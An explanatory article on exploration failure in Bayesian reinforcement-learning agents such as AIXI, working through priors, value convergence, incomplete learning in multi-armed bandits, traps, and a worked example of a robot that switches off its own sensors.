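# Exploration failure: how Bayesian agents such as AIXI get stuck on suboptimal policies

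## What does it mean for a learning agent to get stuck?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives some information and a numerical reward, and tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Exploration failure occurs when such an agent settles into a poor way of acting and never takes the actions that would have shown it a better one. This can happen even to an agent with unlimited computing power and flawless reasoning from evidence. Much of the theory therefore concerns AIXI, an idealised agent with both, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI applies Bayes' rule (the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence) to every world that a computer program could describe.

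For example, a robot chooses one of two corridors each day. The left corridor always yields a reward of 0.5 and the right always yields 1, but the robot does not know what the right one yields. It starts out assigning probability 0.1 to the true world and 0.9 to a world in which the right corridor hides a shaft, where the robot would fall on its first visit and receive a reward of 0 forever. Going left is worth 0.5 a day in both worlds, while going right is worth 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 a day on average, so the robot goes left. The reward for going left is the same in both worlds, so receiving it does not change the probabilities, and the robot makes the same choice the next day. Its calculation is correct given those probabilities, but it will earn half of what it could for as long as it runs.

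### Actions, percepts and value

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the general form of the problem. At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and then receives a percept $e_t=(o_t,r_t)$, with an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The history $h_{<t}=a_1e_1\dots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$ is the sequence of actions and percepts before step $t$. A policy $\pi$ gives the next action, or a probability for each action, after any history. An environment $\nu$ gives the probability $\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$ of each next percept after any history and action. The true environment $\mu$ is the one the agent is in.

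Textbooks usually assume a Markov decision process, in which the latest observation contains everything relevant to what happens next. They often also assume that the agent can get from any situation to any other. Leike drops both assumptions, so an environment may have a corridor that opens on day 300 and closes on day 301, or a shaft that the agent can't climb out of.

An endless sum of rewards can grow without limit, so the agent gives later rewards smaller weights. A discount function assigns a weight $\gamma_k\ge 0$ to each time step $k$, with a finite total, and $\Gamma_t=\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k$ is the weight still to come at step $t$. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, after a given history, is then

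$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k\;\Big|\;h_{<t}\Big].$$

This is the weighted sum of future rewards, averaged over everything that might happen if $\pi$ acts in $\nu$ from here on. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1, so values at step 10 and step 10,000 are comparable. The optimal value $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ is the highest value any policy can reach in $\nu$ from that history.

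The most common choice is geometric discounting, $\gamma_k=\gamma^k$ for some constant $\gamma$ below 1. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, and suppose the robot wastes one day for a reward of 0 and then earns 0.5 every day. The value is

$$0.1\times(0+0.9\times0.5+0.81\times0.5+\dots)=0.45.$$

A robot that never wasted the day would have 0.5, so one lost day costs 0.05.

Discounting also determines how far ahead the agent looks. The effective horizon $H_t(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of steps $k$ for which $\Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t\le\varepsilon$. Whatever happens after that many steps can change the value by at most $\varepsilon$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the horizon is 44 steps at every step. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) instead uses the weights $\gamma_k=1/(k(k+1))$, for which $\Gamma_t=1/t$ and the horizon grows over time. At step 100, half of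 the remaining weight lies more than 100 steps ahead, and at step 1,000, half lies more than 1,000 steps ahead. The paper compares this growth to humans, who generally become less short-sighted as they get older. The horizon matters for exploration because a better course of action may give no reward until the agent has followed it for a long time.

### Beliefs as a mixture of environments

The robot does not know $\mu$. What it has is a countable class $\mathcal{M}$ of environments that it considers possible, and a prior, which gives each of them a weight $w(\nu)>0$. The weighted average of these environments is the Bayesian mixture

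$$\xi(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t}).$$

Here $\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})$ is the probability that $\nu$ gives to the percepts received so far, given the actions taken so far. The double bar marks the actions as inputs, since the environment does not predict them. After a history, each environment has the posterior weight

$$w(\nu\mid h_{<t})=w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}{\xi(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}.$$

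An environment gains weight when it gave the actual percepts a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight when it gave them a lower one. Suppose two surveyors independently report that the right corridor is safe, and each would report this with probability 0.8 if it is safe and 0.2 if it has a shaft. Multiplying each world's prior weight by the probability of both reports gives 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064 for the safe world and 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036 for the world with the shaft, so the safe world's posterior weight is 0.64. If the robot has no further reports to wait for, going right is now worth 0.64, so it goes right. In the original story no surveyor comes, and the left corridor gives no evidence about the right one.

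The value of a policy under the mixture is the average of its values in each environment, weighted by the posterior. A policy is Bayes-optimal if it maximises this average after every history. A Bayes-optimal policy need not be the best policy in $\mu$, and exploration failure is the gap between the two. Leike assumes throughout that $\mu$ belongs to $\mathcal{M}$. The robot meets this condition because it gave the true world a probability of 0.1 from the start, so it does not get stuck because of zero weight on the truth.

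### From Solomonoff's prior to AIXI

Which environments should the class contain, and with what weights? AIXI's answer goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work of 1964 on prediction, and it rests on the idea of a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with a fixed task. A universal one, $U$, can do the task of any other: for every Turing machine $T$ there is a program $p$ such that $U(p,x)=T(x)$ for every input $x$. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it and halts,

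$$K(x)=\min\{|p| : U(p)=x\}.$$

A million zeros in a row have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list of results. Changing $U$ shifts all of these lengths by at most a constant.

Solomonoff's distribution gives a string $x$ the probability

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,x\sqsubseteq U(p)}2^{-|p|},$$

where $x\sqsubseteq U(p)$ means that the output of $p$ begins with $x$. This is the probability that $U$ prints something beginning with $x$ when its input is a run of fair coin flips. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a program 20 bits longer than its rival counts for about a millionth as much. No program that fits the data drops out altogether. Leike connects the first feature with Ockham's razor and the second with Epicurus, who advised keeping every explanation that agrees with the observations.

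An agent needs a version in which the program also reads its actions:

$$\xi(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})=\sum_{p\,:\,e_{<t}\sqsubseteq U(p,a_{<t})}2^{-|p|}.$$

One can also start from the environments and give each the prior weight $w(\nu)=2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the complexity of the environment's number in a list of the whole class. This is the Solomonoff prior over environments. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, treat the two definitions as equivalent, though the resulting numbers need not be equal. They use "universal prior" more broadly, for any prior that gives positive weight to every environment in the class. The class includes all computable environments and also some that may stop producing percepts, which one can read as the agent's death.

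AIXI is the agent that is Bayes-optimal under this prior. After history $h_{<t}$ it takes an action

$$a_t\in\arg\max_{a}\;\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{e}\xi(e\mid h_{<t}a)\,\Big(\gamma_t r+\Gamma_{t+1}V^*_{\xi}(h_{<t}ae)\Big),$$

where $r$ is the reward contained in the percept $e$. For each possible action, the formula goes through every percept that might follow and weights it by its probability under the mixture. It then adds the immediate reward to the best value attainable afterwards. That later value has the same form, so the calculation alternates without end between choosing the best action and averaging over percepts.

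No computer can carry this out exactly. Leike regards AIXI as a description of what strong AI would be if we ignored the engineering, and advises against reading it as a plan for building anything. The wider theory, Universal AI, is still useful as a reference point. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, call it the theoretically well-understood endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence. The idealisation is useful for studying exploration because AIXI's failures can't be due to too little computation or too narrow a range of hypotheses.

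### Why Bayes-optimal agents seemed to need no extra exploration

An agent exploits when it takes the action that looks best on present evidence, and explores when it takes a different action in order to learn. Exploring gives up reward now and may do lasting damage, while failing to explore may lose more reward later. A common practical method is to act at random with some small probability. Leike illustrates how weak this method is with DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to get past several obstacles to a key before receiving any reward, and DQN scored nothing because random moves almost never get that far.

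The Bayesian approach appeared to make such devices unnecessary. In AIXI's formula, the later value $V^*_\xi(h_{<t}ae)$ already depends on what the agent will have learned from the percept $e$. Information therefore has a value in units of reward, and the agent seeks it when that value exceeds the reward it expects to give up to get it.

The robot can illustrate this too if its fear is milder. Suppose it gives probability 0.9 to a world in which the right corridor is empty and always yields 0, and 0.1 to a world in which it always yields 1. The robot can look once and come back if it finds nothing. With $\gamma=0.9$, looking is worth 0.45 in the first world (it loses one day, as in the earlier sum) and 1 in the second. The average is 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.505, just above the 0.5 from staying left. So the robot looks, although the expected reward of the visit itself is only 0.1. It is as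 pessimistic as the robot that feared the shaft, but if it finds nothing, it loses only one day's reward.

The margin is small. If $\gamma$ is 0.8, looking is worth 0.46, and the robot stays in the left corridor forever. Leike therefore warns against treating the Bayes-optimal policy as pure exploitation, because it explores when exploring is Bayes-optimal, but in general classes of environments it does not explore completely.

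There were also good mathematical reasons for optimism. The simplest problems in the field are multi-armed bandits, rows of slot machines with fixed but unknown odds. Leike recounts that in 1979 John Gittins found a way to compute the Bayes-optimal policy for these problems from a single number for each machine. Hutter later proved a much more general result, the self-optimising theorem. If there is a sequence of policies whose shortfall from the optimal value shrinks to zero in every environment of the class, along the history the agent actually meets, then the Bayes-optimal policy's shortfall in the true environment also shrinks to zero along that history.

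To prove this, average each policy's shortfall over the posterior. The Bayes-optimal policy has the smallest average of any policy, so if the other policies' average goes to zero, the Bayes-optimal policy's must too. No term in that average is negative, so the true environment's term, which is its posterior weight times the shortfall there, also goes to zero. With probability 1 the true environment's posterior weight does not fall to zero, so the shortfall there must go to zero.

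Hutter applied the theorem to finite Markov decision processes in which the agent can always recover, for discount functions whose horizon grows. In such a process, an agent could explore everything again from scratch within a vanishing fraction of its horizon, so suitable policies exist whatever the history. Outside such classes, it matters a lot which policy produced the history, and Leike calls the theorem a source of great confusion for this reason. If a different policy that explores more produced the history, the theorem guarantees only that a Bayesian agent would do well given the resulting evidence, not that it would have collected that evidence itself.

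Lattimore and Hutter describe Hutter's conjecture, later proved false, that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable stochastic environments. Weak asymptotic optimality means roughly that the agent's shortfall, averaged over time, goes to zero in each environment. The conjecture fitted the common assumption, which they also mention, that Bayesian agents handle the trade-off between exploration and exploitation in a principled way.

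### Learning, stuck and trapped

We can judge whether an agent is stuck by the shortfall $V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$, the difference between the best value attainable in the true environment from the present history and the value of the agent's current policy. Low reward alone does not show that an agent is stuck.

An agent that is still learning has a shortfall that will disappear as it follows its own policy. In the first world, the right corridor is safe and yields 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, a robot that goes left today and right from tomorrow on has value 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.95, so its shortfall is 0.05 today and 0 tomorrow. Any agent that starts in ignorance will have some shortfall of this kind, because it cannot act optimally before it knows which world it is in.

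The robot that never goes right has a shortfall of 0.5 today and on every later day. It is stuck because a better policy is still available, but under its own policy it will never switch to it. On the first day, the two robots do the same thing and have the same history. Whether an agent is stuck depends on everything it would go on to do, so a finite record of its behaviour cannot establish that it is stuck unless one also knows its policy. The robot itself cannot tell from its history either, because computing the shortfall requires knowing $\mu$.

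A trap is a situation from which no later action can regain the value that was available before. Suppose the shaft is real and the robot walks into it. The robot's value is now 0, but so is the best value it can still attain, so its shortfall is 0 and by this measure it acts optimally. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that it is odd for an agent to count as optimal once it has walked into an inescapable "hell" state, but they consider this an apparently unavoidable consequence of learning in environments where recovery isn't guaranteed.

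Suppose that in one world, going left on the first day brings reward 0 for ever and going right brings reward 1 for ever, while in a second world the corridors are swapped. The robot has no evidence about which world it is in, and whichever corridor it picks first, it will get reward 0 for ever in one of them. Every agent would therefore fail a standard that compared it with the best it could have done from the first day. An agent can meet a standard that measures from the present history, but that standard doesn't count irreversible mistakes the agent has already made.

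An agent can become trapped without making a rash move. If the right corridor closes for good on day 300, the robot that has always gone left loses its better option. Its best attainable value drops from 1 to 0.5, and its shortfall drops from 0.5 to 0. The robot has gone from stuck to trapped, although its reward has stayed the same.

Much experimental work hides the difference. Leike notes that an agent that loses an Atari game starts the same game again, so no mistake is final, whereas a robot that drives off a cliff may learn nothing further. When an agent can always restart, one can treat getting stuck as too little exploration and push the agent to try more. The robot in front of the right corridor cannot restart. Entering would get it unstuck if the corridor is safe but destroy it if the shaft is real, and its history before entering is the same in both cases.

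## Why does a Bayesian agent's learning not correct its mistake?

Bayes' rule shifts belief between two environments only when they give different probabilities to the percepts the agent actually receives. To see this, take two environments $\nu$ and $\nu'$ and divide one posterior weight by the other. The mixture $\xi$ appears in both and cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{w(\nu\mid h_{<t})}{w(\nu'\mid h_{<t})}=\frac{w(\nu)}{w(\nu')}\cdot\frac{\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}{\nu'(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}.$$

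The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If both environments assign the same probability to every percept while the agent follows its policy, this ratio stays at 1 and the odds between them stay at their prior value. The robot at first considers the world with the shaft nine times as probable as the safe world, and it will still do so after a thousand years in the left corridor.

The robot can learn a good deal in the meantime. Suppose it is also unsure about the left corridor. It gives probability 0.45 to the world with the shaft and 0.05 to the safe world, and in both the left corridor always yields 0.5. The remaining 0.5 goes to worlds in which the left corridor yields 0 or 1 at random. The first reward of 0.5 rules those out, which raises the weights of the other two worlds to 0.9 and 0.1. The weight of the false world, the one with the shaft, has doubled on good evidence, because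 that evidence ruled out other worlds but did not change the nine-to-one odds between these two.

The mistake lasts only if the two hypotheses agree exactly on what the robot will observe in the left corridor. Suppose the robot feels a draught there on half of all days if the right corridor is safe, and on 60% of days if it hides a shaft. In the safe world, each day adds an average of about 0.02 to the logarithm of the odds in favour of safety. The initial odds were nine to one against safety, and the logarithm of nine is about 2.2, so the draught cancels them after about 108 days on average. If the draught were equally likely in both worlds, it would never change the odds. Leike and Hutter rely on exact agreement in their dogmatic prior, whose punishing environment copies the mixture's predictions for as long as the agent follows one chosen policy.

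### What the agent does learn

A Bayesian agent does come to know how well its own policy works. Suppose it follows a policy $\pi$ in the true environment $\mu$, and $\mu$ belongs to the class it considers possible. Then, with probability 1,

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\to 0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty.$$

The value a Bayesian agent expects from its policy approaches the policy's true value, a property called on-policy value convergence. Hutter proved in 2005 that the error goes to zero in mean. Leike strengthened this to convergence with probability 1 and extended it to learners other than the Bayesian mixture.

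The proof uses the fact that the mixture gives every event at least $w(\mu)$ times its probability under $\mu$, so anything that can happen in $\mu$ has positive probability under the mixture. The predictions of the mixture and $\mu$ therefore merge, meaning that the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event, however far ahead, shrinks to zero as the history grows. A value is the average of a quantity between 0 and 1, so the two values can't differ by more than this.

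For the robot, convergence is complete on the first day, because it expects 0.5 a day from the left corridor and gets it. But the theorem doesn't limit how far $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ can fall below $V^*_{\mu}$. Leike points out that the agent learns the value of the actions it takes, not of those it doesn't take. The robot values going right permanently at 0.1 when the true value is 1, and this error never shrinks.

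The theorem also shows which way the error must go. Suppose a Bayes-optimal agent with policy $\pi$ stays stuck although some other policy $\tilde\pi$ remains clearly better. In the long run,

$$V^{\tilde\pi}_{\xi}\;\le\;V^{\pi}_{\xi}\;\approx\;V^{\pi}_{\mu}\;<\;V^{\tilde\pi}_{\mu}.$$

The first step holds because $\pi$ is best under the agent's beliefs, the second follows from on-policy convergence, and the third holds because the agent is stuck. So the agent underestimates the better policy. An agent that overestimates a policy enough will follow it, receive less than it expected and revise its beliefs. If the robot wrongly believes that an empty right corridor yields 1, it goes there, finds nothing and comes back. But an underestimate keeps the agent away from the percepts that would correct it. The agent also can't detect the problem by comparing its forecasts with its results, because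 in the long run the forecasts for its own policy are right.

This limitation does not depend on averaging over many environments. Leike proves the same convergence for a learner based on minimum description length, which at each step adopts the single environment that best combines a short description with a good fit to the percepts. It too learns the value of the policy it follows, with no guarantee about other policies. Leike proves a weaker result for a speed prior, which gives less weight to programs that take longer to run. In that case, the error vanishes only on average over time, and only if the effective horizon is bounded and the environment's probabilities can be estimated in polynomial time.

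### Why prediction alone is easier

Solomonoff's distribution $M$ works much better for an observer that only predicts. The observer guesses the next bit of a sequence and then sees the true bit, whether or not the guess was right. Suppose it always guesses the bit to which $M$ gives more weight, and that the shortest program for the sequence has $K$ bits, so its weight is $2^{-K}$. Each wrong guess removes at least half of the remaining weight, because the programs that did not print the true bit drop out. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below $2^{-K}$, since the correct program is never removed. The observer therefore makes at most $K$ errors, even if the sequence never ends.

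Changing the universal machine does limited harm here, because it raises complexities by at most the length of a program that lets the new machine imitate the old one. If the shortest program for the sequence has 1,000 bits and the imitating program has 200, the limit rises from 1,000 errors to 1,200. Leike and Hutter note that someone could design a machine on which the shortest program is longer than $m$ bits, so that the bound allows $m$ errors or more. Even then the number is finite, so the effect of the choice of machine becomes negligible over a long enough sequence.

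AIXI inherits this success only for the percepts that follow its own actions. According to Leike and Hutter, it learns to predict these with few errors in total, but it retains the bias of its prior indefinitely, and no invariance theorem can hold for it. Suppose there are only two possible worlds, and on one machine the program for the world with the shaft is three bits shorter than the program for the safe world. The prior then makes the world with the shaft eight times as likely, so the robot gives the safe world a probability of 1/9. On another machine the safe world's program is three bits shorter, and the probability is 8/9. A predictor that started from the wrong machine would make a few extra errors, but the robot earns 0.5 a day forever on the first machine and 1 a day on the second.

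### When one look is worth its price

A simple example can show how pessimistic an agent must be before it stops exploring. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of $r$ at every step. With probability $p$, an untried action gives a reward of 1 at every step; otherwise, it gives 0 at every step. Trying it once shows the agent which is true, and the agent can return to the safe action afterwards.

If the agent tries the new action, then with probability $p$ it gets 1 for ever, which has value 1. With probability $1-p$ it gets nothing for one step and $r$ from then on, which has value $\gamma r$ under geometric discounting. Staying with the safe action has value $r$. So the agent explores when

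$$p+(1-p)\gamma r>r,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{r(1-\gamma)}{1-\gamma r}.$$

The agent gains nothing by waiting to decide whether to try the alternative, because its beliefs don't change while it takes the safe action, and under geometric discounting it faces the same problem every day. If trying the alternative isn't worthwhile on the first day, it never will be.

If the agent cannot return, the bad case is worth 0 instead of $\gamma r$, so the agent explores only when $p>r$. For $r=0.5$, the thresholds are as follows.

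| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Explores if it can return and $p$ exceeds | Explores if it cannot return and $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.091 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.5 |

Let $p=0.3$, and let the safe action be worth 0.5. With $\gamma=0.9$, trying the new action is worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.615, so the agent explores. With $\gamma=0.5$, trying it is worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.475, so the agent stays with the safe action forever. If the agent cannot return to the safe action, trying the new one is worth 0.3 whatever the discount factor, so it never explores. For the robot that considered looking into a possibly empty corridor, $\gamma$ was 0.9 and $p$ was 0.1, only just above the threshold of 0.091.

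Patience therefore helps only where the agent can recover. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the first threshold falls towards zero, because one lost step matters less compared with an endless gain. The second threshold stays the same, because an agent that falls into a shaft loses all future reward.

A horizon that grows over time has a stronger effect. Suppose the agent uses Lattimore and Hutter's weights $1/(k(k+1))$ and can return if the action disappoints. With $r=0.5$ and $p=0.3$, trying the action on the first day is worse than never trying it, because that day carries half of the total weight. The second day carries a third of the weight that remains, and the third day a quarter. A Bayes-optimal agent tries the action on the third day. With $p=0.01$ it waits until about day 196. It explores eventually for any $p$ above zero, because the weight of one lost day, relative to what remains, shrinks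 towards zero.

An agent that never tries the other action can still be right about the odds. If three in ten untried actions of this kind pay 1, then $p=0.3$ is exactly the right belief. With $\gamma=0.5$ the agent still passes up the untried action every time, and in three cases out of ten it permanently forgoes half of the attainable reward.

### Incomplete learning in bandits

Economists and statisticians encountered this problem long before AIXI, in multi-armed bandits, where they call each available action an "arm". Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a firm that does not know the demand for its product. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* notes that such a monopolist's pricing problem is often analogous to a two-armed bandit. Each price is an arm, and the firm learns how customers respond to a price by charging it.

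*On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017) describes Rothschild's question of whether a firm that maximises expected discounted profit will choose the best arm infinitely often. It need not, and with positive probability it never identifies the best arm. Rothschild called this incomplete learning. Herbert Robbins had already pointed out in 1952 that a greedy player, who always picks the arm with the best average so far, can get stuck on an inferior one, and he proposed experiments at scheduled times as a cure. Unlike the greedy player, Rothschild's firm takes full account of what it may learn from each sale, but it can still end up at the wrong price.

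Suppose an agent thinks a slot machine is equally likely to be good or bad. A good machine pays 1 with probability 0.8, a bad one pays 1 with probability 0.2, and both pay 0 otherwise. A second machine always pays 0.5. Each win on the first machine multiplies the agent's odds that it is good by 4, and each loss divides them by 4.

With $\gamma=0.5$, the first try is worth at least 0.545, so the agent makes it. If it loses, the probability that the machine is good drops to 0.2, and the next try would pay 0.32 on average. Even if that try revealed the machine's type for certain, its value would be only

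$$0.5\times0.32+0.5\times(0.2\times0.8+0.8\times0.5)=0.44.$$

The safe machine is worth 0.5, so the agent switches to it. Playing the safe machine gives no evidence about the other machine, so the agent never switches back.

More generally, this agent leaves as soon as its losses exceed its wins by one. On a bad machine this is certain to happen eventually, so the agent never stays with one forever. On a good machine it happens with probability 0.2/0.8 = 1/4, and the agent then gets 0.5 a step instead of 0.8. An agent with $\gamma=0.9$ leaves only when losses exceed wins by two, which happens on a good machine with probability 1/16. A still more patient agent is even less likely to leave a good machine. But for every $\gamma$ below 1, there is some excess of losses at which the agent expects more from leaving than from another try, and a good machine can produce that excess by chance.

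*Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (2015) gives a corresponding result for a continuous-time choice between a safe and a risky arm. The agent learns the truth if and only if it spends an infinite amount of time on the risky arm. Under the optimal policy, this happens only if its belief always stays above the threshold at which it switches to the safe arm.

The Gittins index, the single number for each machine that Gittins found in 1979, extends this reasoning to any number of arms. Exact Bayesian solutions to bandit problems are mostly too expensive to compute, as *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) explains, but with discounting over an infinite future it is optimal to play the arm with the highest index. An arm's index is the payoff at which the agent would be indifferent between that arm and a safe one. In the earlier example of the untried action,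 solving the threshold formula for $r$ gives

$$r=\frac{p}{1-\gamma+\gamma p}.$$

For $p=0.3$ the index is about 0.81 when $\gamma=0.9$ and about 0.46 when $\gamma=0.5$. The immediate expected payoff is 0.3 in both cases, and the difference between the index and 0.3 is the value of finding out. Only the first index exceeds the safe payoff of 0.5, so only the more patient agent explores. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) notes that every proof that the index rule is optimal needs both geometric discounting and an infinite horizon, and that the result does not hold in general for other discount functions.

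An arm's index changes only when the agent plays that arm. If bad luck pushes the better arm's index below the level at which the worse arm's index settles, it stays there because the agent no longer plays the better arm. The likelihood ratio freezes as before, but after some learning instead of at the start. Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram proved a more general result in 1992. *Bandit problems with infinitely many arms* (2012) reports it as follows: whenever an optimal strategy under geometric discounting selects an arm, there is a positive probability that it will select that arm forever.

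Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, gave a simple proof of incomplete learning for the discounted multi-armed bandit. It generalised Rothschild's result for two arms that each either give a reward or don't, and a result by Banks and Sundaram that required a prior with finitely many possibilities. Francetich and Kreps (2023), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, treat it as well known that, with independent arms and discounted rewards, the agent always has a positive probability of optimally settling for an inferior arm.

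An optimal Bayesian agent settles on the worse arm with positive probability when it discounts future rewards geometrically, each arm gives evidence only about itself, the agent's beliefs leave open which arm is better, and payoffs are noisy enough that bad luck can make the better arm seem not worth trying again. Without noise, the agent may learn everything it needs. In the example of the untried action, an agent with $\gamma=0.9$ and $p=0.3$ tries the action once, learns the truth and chooses correctly from then on.

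Discounting matters just as much. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) lists the claim that the Gittins rule leads to incomplete learning as a myth of the field, because it is true only with discounting. F. P. Kelly proved in 1981 that the undiscounted version learns completely. Discounting also explains why incomplete learning doesn't contradict Hutter's self-optimising theorem. A bandit is recoverable, since the player can always return to any arm, but Hutter's result for recoverable processes requires a growing horizon, and geometric discounting keeps the horizon constant.

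The missing information isn't hard to get, either. Leike mentions a simple rule that comes close to optimal play in bandits in the long run. At step $t$, the player acts at random with probability $1/t$ and otherwise plays the arm with the best average, so it keeps returning to every arm. The optimal discounted player could do the same, but it expects to gain less from the information than it would lose in reward by exploring.

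The remaining condition is that arms give evidence only about themselves. Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis, in *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy*, studied arms whose average payoffs all depend on one unknown number, as similar advertisements might all depend on the taste of the same public. Arm $\ell$ pays

$$\eta_\ell+u_\ell Z+\text{noise},$$

where the agent knows $\eta_\ell$ and $u_\ell$ and has to learn $Z$. If no $u_\ell$ is zero, every payoff from every arm carries information about $Z$. The agent then learns $Z$ whatever policy it follows, and the optimal discounted policy settles on the best arm with probability 1. Even a greedy policy does so, with no deliberate exploration at all.

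A single safe arm, one with $u_\ell=0$, can undo this. Its payoffs carry no information about $Z$, so the agent's beliefs stop changing while it plays that arm. Mersereau and colleagues prove, for normally distributed $Z$ and noise, that if the safe arm is best for some value of $Z$, then the optimal policy has a positive probability of settling on it forever when another arm is better.

The agent need not start with such an arm, because it can drift towards an uninformative action. Easley and Kiefer (1988) showed in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* that in a general class of discounted control problems, an agent's beliefs converge, but not always to the truth. Complete learning is optimal in only some of these problems. Keskin and Zeevi found a related failure in a simpler learner, which repeatedly estimates an unknown quantity and then acts as if the estimate were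 exact. With positive probability, its estimates converge to a wrong value at which its actions no longer produce useful data.

Keskin and Zeevi show that fluctuations in the unknown quantity are not generally enough to free such a learner, even when small variations in its actions would be. The learner escapes if the quantity drifts away from the uninformative point faster than a critical rate. This requires the learner to observe the change, which an agent that has switched off its own sensors could not do.

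## What happens when an agent switches off its own sensors?

An agent that cuts off its own inputs is an extreme case of exploration failure, because almost nothing it receives afterwards can change its beliefs. The robot in the examples below is invented, not taken from the literature on AIXI, but what happens to it follows from the definitions given earlier.

AIXI receives a percept at every step, even while its sensors are off, and every percept includes a reward. Suppose that on each day without a signal, the robot's receiver registers a blank observation and a default reward of $d$.

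Whether switching off is a mistake depends on $d$. If $d=1$, the blank percept brings the highest possible reward, so AIXI can do no better than switch off, whatever it believes about the world. It is then neither stuck nor trapped, although it may do no useful work for its designers. If $d=0$, switching off for good can't beat any other plan, because rewards are never negative. The examples below use $d=0.5$.

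### When switching off looks worthwhile

AIXI switches off its sensors when it expects more reward from blank percepts than from the best plan that keeps the sensors on for at least one more day. Suppose the robot has just arrived in a warehouse. With probability $p$, the work there gives a reward of 1 every day, and otherwise it gives 0. The robot can find out which by working for one day, and it can still switch off the next day. This is the same choice between a safe and an untried action as in the previous section, with switching off as the safe action.

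With $p=0.2$, a robot with $\gamma=0.9$ therefore keeps its sensors on and finds out, while one with $\gamma=0.5$ switches them off before it has done any work. With $p=0.05$, even the more patient robot switches them off. AIXI doesn't value information for its own sake. It keeps its sensors on if its prior gives enough weight to worlds in which the information would lead to more reward. In an online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a paper on the tension between learning and staying safe, a co-author says that one can say little in general about how much a Bayesian agent will explore or learn, because it all depends on the prior.

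### A switch that the robot could reverse

Now suppose that the robot has worked in the warehouse for a year and received a reward of 1 every day. It gives probability 0.9 to a world in which the power grid becomes dangerous tonight. In that world, a surge will destroy the receiver on the first day that the sensors are on, and the reward will be 0 forever. In the other world, the true one, the grid is fine and the work still earns a reward of 1 every day. Keeping the sensors on is worth 0.1 and switching them off is worth 0.5, so the robot switches them off.

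The robot could switch its sensors back on any later day. But while they stay off, it is certain to get a blank observation and a reward of 0.5 in both worlds, so its odds stay at nine to one in favour of the surge. It makes the same calculation every morning, never tests whether the surge is real, and remains stuck with a shortfall of 0.5.

The switch is reversible, but the robot acts on its belief that restarting is probably fatal. If it believed that a bad restart would lose it only one day's reward, a probability of 0.1 for the calm world would be just enough to make it restart, by the previous section's threshold formula. Because it believes it could not recover from a bad restart, it needs a probability above 0.5. Making the switch reversible therefore solves the problem only if the robot's prior also gives enough weight to a safe restart.

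The blank percepts can still rule out other worlds. If the robot thought an engineer might restore its sensors within 30 days, it can reject that possibility on day 31. It has learned something about how long the blackout lasts, but nothing about whether to end it. Thinking longer doesn't help, because AIXI by definition has already worked out every consequence of its evidence.

The robot's motors may still work, but as long as it doesn't plan to switch the sensors back on, every other action leads to the same blank percepts and the same reward. AIXI is therefore indifferent between these actions, and whether the robot stands still or drives into the shelves depends on whatever tie-breaking rule is used.

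Testing one sensor could free the robot if, under its hypotheses, the result also applies to the others. Suppose it has two cameras, and in the dangerous world restarting a camera burns out that camera but leaves the receiver intact. The robot can then restart one camera to learn whether restarting the other is safe. If restarting either camera would destroy the receiver, the partial test is as dangerous as the full one.

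### A permanent switch

If the robot can't undo the switch, its percepts are the same as before. The odds between the surge and the calm grid stay at nine to one, but they no longer affect any decision because every policy now earns 0.5 a day. The robot is trapped, like the one whose better corridor closed permanently. The robot with the reversible switch has the same reward and the same beliefs about the grid. The only difference is that it can undo the switch, though it never does.

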